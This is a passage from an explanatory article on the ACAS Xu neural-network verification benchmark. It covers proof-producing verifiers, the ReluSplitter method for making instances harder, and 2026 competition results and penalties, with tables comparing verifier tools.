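The comparison with the earlier branch-and-bound method is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues report that it timed out after two hours on all nine networks. Their version always cut the longest side of a box, whereas Boetius and colleagues got their best results with a rule that estimates which cut will help most. Such a method also has valid limits when it times out, but the table omits them.

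Neither study measures how often the networks would violate φ2 in flight, because that would require knowing the distribution of real encounters. The training data would not necessarily provide that distribution, and Boetius and colleagues note that those data are not public.

### Proofs that a second program can check

A violation rate adds detail to a SAT answer. For an UNSAT answer, a proof-producing verifier records its reasoning in a form that a much simpler program can check. Without such a proof, accepting the answer means trusting the verifier's entire calculation.

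Such a proof is a tree of cases with a contradiction at the end of every branch. Consider the small network again, with the property that y is at most 1 for x between −1 and 1. A counterexample would need y > 1. In the branch where x is positive or zero, the proof lists three facts:

y − x = 0
x ≤ 1
−y < −1

Adding them gives 0 < 0, which is impossible. In the other branch, the facts are y + x = 0, −x ≤ 1 and −y < −1, and adding them again gives 0 < 0. The checker only has to confirm that each fact is part of the problem, that the sums are right, and that the two branches cover every x. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the contradictions.

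In a larger network, the proof has to multiply each equation by a suitable number before adding them. By Farkas' lemma, such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear conditions has no solution. A solver has to find them, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition, which is little enough work to do in exact fractions. Doing so would remove the doubt about rounding that Katz and colleagues left open in 2017.

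The split counts from 2017 give a rough idea of how large these proofs would be. Reluplex averaged about 37,000 splits for each proof of φ1, and a tree with that many splits has about as many branches that end in a contradiction. An ACAS Xu network has 305 equations, one for each hidden unit and each score. With one 8-byte multiplier per equation, a proof of φ1 would take up about 90 megabytes, compared with 3 megabytes for φ3. Checking the larger proof would require around 500 million multiplications, which would take seconds in ordinary arithmetic and longer in exact fractions. These estimates leave out the steps that justify any bounds the solver tightened. A verifier that needs fewer splits would produce a smaller proof.

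Isac, Barrett and colleagues report in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* that their version of Marabou produced proofs in almost all cases, with little added running time. Ladner and colleagues cite two later works as signs that the field is growing: *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) and *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2026). Duong and Nguyen also develop NeuralSAT.

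The most useful proofs on this set would be for φ2 on N(3,3) and N(4,2), where the 2017 results conflict with later ones. Several verifiers already agree that the property holds there, so the same result from another verifier would add little. A proof checked in exact arithmetic would rule out a verifier bug or rounding error as the source of the answer, although the network and property files would still have to be the right ones.

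### Harder instances made from old ones

Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University argue that many benchmarks no longer test modern verifiers well because their instances are too easy or too hard. Their program ReluSplitter rewrites the network in an existing instance so that it computes the same function but is harder to analyze.

It does this by targeting hidden units that a verifier can settle at once. Suppose a unit's incoming sum z always lies between 2 and 6 in the input region. The unit is always active, and its output is simply z. Now replace it with two units

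p = ReLU(z − 4) and q = ReLU(4 − z),

and compute ReLU(p − q + 4) in an additional layer. If z = 5, then p = 1, q = 0 and the result is 5. If z = 3, then p = 0, q = 1 and the result is 3. The expression p − q + 4 always equals z, so the network gives the same outputs as before for every input.

For a verifier, though, the easy unit has become two undecided ones, because z − 4 and 4 − z can each be positive or negative. If it uses the triangle approximation described earlier, it knows only that p and q each lie between 0 and 1 when z = 4. The result could then be anything from 3 to 5, although the true value is exactly 4. Such errors add up over many units and force the verifier to split more often. (This is the idea in a simple form, and ReluSplitter's own formulas may differ.)

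The 2026 competition included a benchmark of 120 instances made this way. Ladner and colleagues list its sources as ACAS Xu and three sets of image classifiers. It contains both original and rewritten instances, and the rewritten ones have three times the time limit. The table below compares the share of these instances each program solved with its share on the ordinary ACAS Xu set.

| Program | ACAS Xu | ReluSplitter benchmark |
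|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 100% | 100% |
| Vibecheck | 100% | 100% |
| PyRAT | 100% | 78.3% |
| NeuralSAT | 98.4% | 90.0% |
| Bright | 96.2% | 68.3% |
| ACT | 95.7% | 90.0% |
| NNV | 95.2% | 47.5% |
| n2v | 63.4% | 27.5% |
| SuperSimple | 49.5% | 43.3% |

PyRAT tied with α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck on ACAS Xu, but only those two solved everything in the new benchmark. The drop for the other programs can't be attributed to the rewriting alone, because the image classifiers have many more inputs than the ACAS Xu networks. Measuring the effect on ACAS Xu would require results for each of its instances before and after the rewrite, but the published totals combine all four sources.

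The 2026 extended track also had two new benchmarks named after ACAS Xu, isomorphic_acasxu_2026 and monotonic_acasxu_2026, with 50 instances each. Both come only in VNN-LIB 2.0, which can express properties involving more than one network or several runs of the same network. The names suggest that one compares networks that should behave alike and the other tests whether an output moves in one direction as an input grows, but Ladner and colleagues had no descriptions of them yet. α,β-CROWN earned the full 600 points across the track's six benchmarks, so no other program beat it on either of these two.

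Li and colleagues trained new networks to imitate the originals, with tanh, a smooth function, in place of ReLU. Methods that follow the linear pieces of a ReLU network cannot analyze these copies exactly. For the copy of N(1,6), their method took 264 seconds to bound the probability of satisfying the property between 0.9815 and 0.9995.

### Teaching and regression tests

Tutorials still use the original instances. Those for MathWorks software, NNV and CAISAR all use ACAS Xu properties as examples. Beginners can picture an intruder aircraft straight ahead more easily than a tiny change to thousands of pixels. The networks are also small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, and learners can compare their results with known answers.

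Because its answers are known, the set is also useful for regression tests, which developers run after every change to check that the program still works. A test that ran Agate on almost any ACAS Xu instance where the property fails, then fed the reported input back into the network, would have revealed the bug that made Agate's counterexamples wrong in 2026. Ladner and colleagues include a statement from Agate's developer, David Shriver, that he has since fixed the bug and improved his tests to catch similar errors.

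A few instances can catch a good range of mistakes. φ3 holds on N(1,1) and fails on N(1,7), so a program that always gives the same answer gets one of them wrong. φ5 tests whether the program handles an "or" in the output condition, and φ6 adds an "or" in the inputs. Running just φ5, φ9 and φ10 beforehand would have exposed ACT's three wrong answers in 2026.

### Is a solved set still worth scoring?

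Konstantin Kaulen considers a benchmark largely solved, and of limited value for measuring further progress, if his deliberately basic program SuperSimple solves almost all of it. Ladner and colleagues reproduce his description of the program, which includes this test. ACAS Xu is not largely solved by this standard, because SuperSimple solved only half of it. In the same competition, the program solved 99 percent of a malware-classification benchmark.

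Kaulen's test shows whether a benchmark is hard for simple methods, but not whether it can rank the best ones, which ACAS Xu can't do. α,β-CROWN beat Vibecheck by 65.4 points in the regular track, but none of that margin came from ACAS Xu, where both got full marks. The two programs tied on 13 of the track's 24 benchmarks, so dropping every benchmark on which the leaders tie would remove more than half of the track.

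ACAS Xu still separates lower-ranked verifiers well. In 2026, verifiers solved between 46 and 100 percent of the instances. Developers of a new verifier can use the set to get a quick indication of whether its basic methods work and which kinds of instance it cannot handle yet.

The case for ACAS Xu as a detector of wrong answers is weaker. Eight programs received penalties somewhere in the regular track, but only three of them received any on ACAS Xu:

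| Program | Penalties on ACAS Xu | Penalties in the whole regular track |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 46 | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 0 | 94 |
| nnenum | 1 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 14 |
| ACT | 3 | 10 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 0 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 1 |

A wrong answer on ACAS Xu is good evidence of a bug in a verifier, but a clean result is little evidence of how the verifier will behave on other benchmarks. In the clearest example, NeuralSAT made no mistakes on ACAS Xu but received 86 penalties on safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers, and 8 on SoundnessBench.

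Other benchmarks are better suited to finding such errors. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples deliberately made hard to find, so it can reveal when a verifier answers UNSAT too readily. SAT ReLU encodes logic puzzles whose answers its designer knew in advance, and SuperSimple got 14 of them wrong. ACAS Xu has no such built-in answers, and although its counterexamples can be checked directly, its 139 UNSAT answers depend on the correctness of the verifiers that produced them.

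Ladner and colleagues suggest that future competitions could include scored benchmarks to track progress from year to year. ACAS Xu can already be used partly for this, because its instances and time limit have stayed the same since 2021. But the best programs cannot improve their scores on it any further, and without a time bonus the scores no longer show whether they are getting faster.
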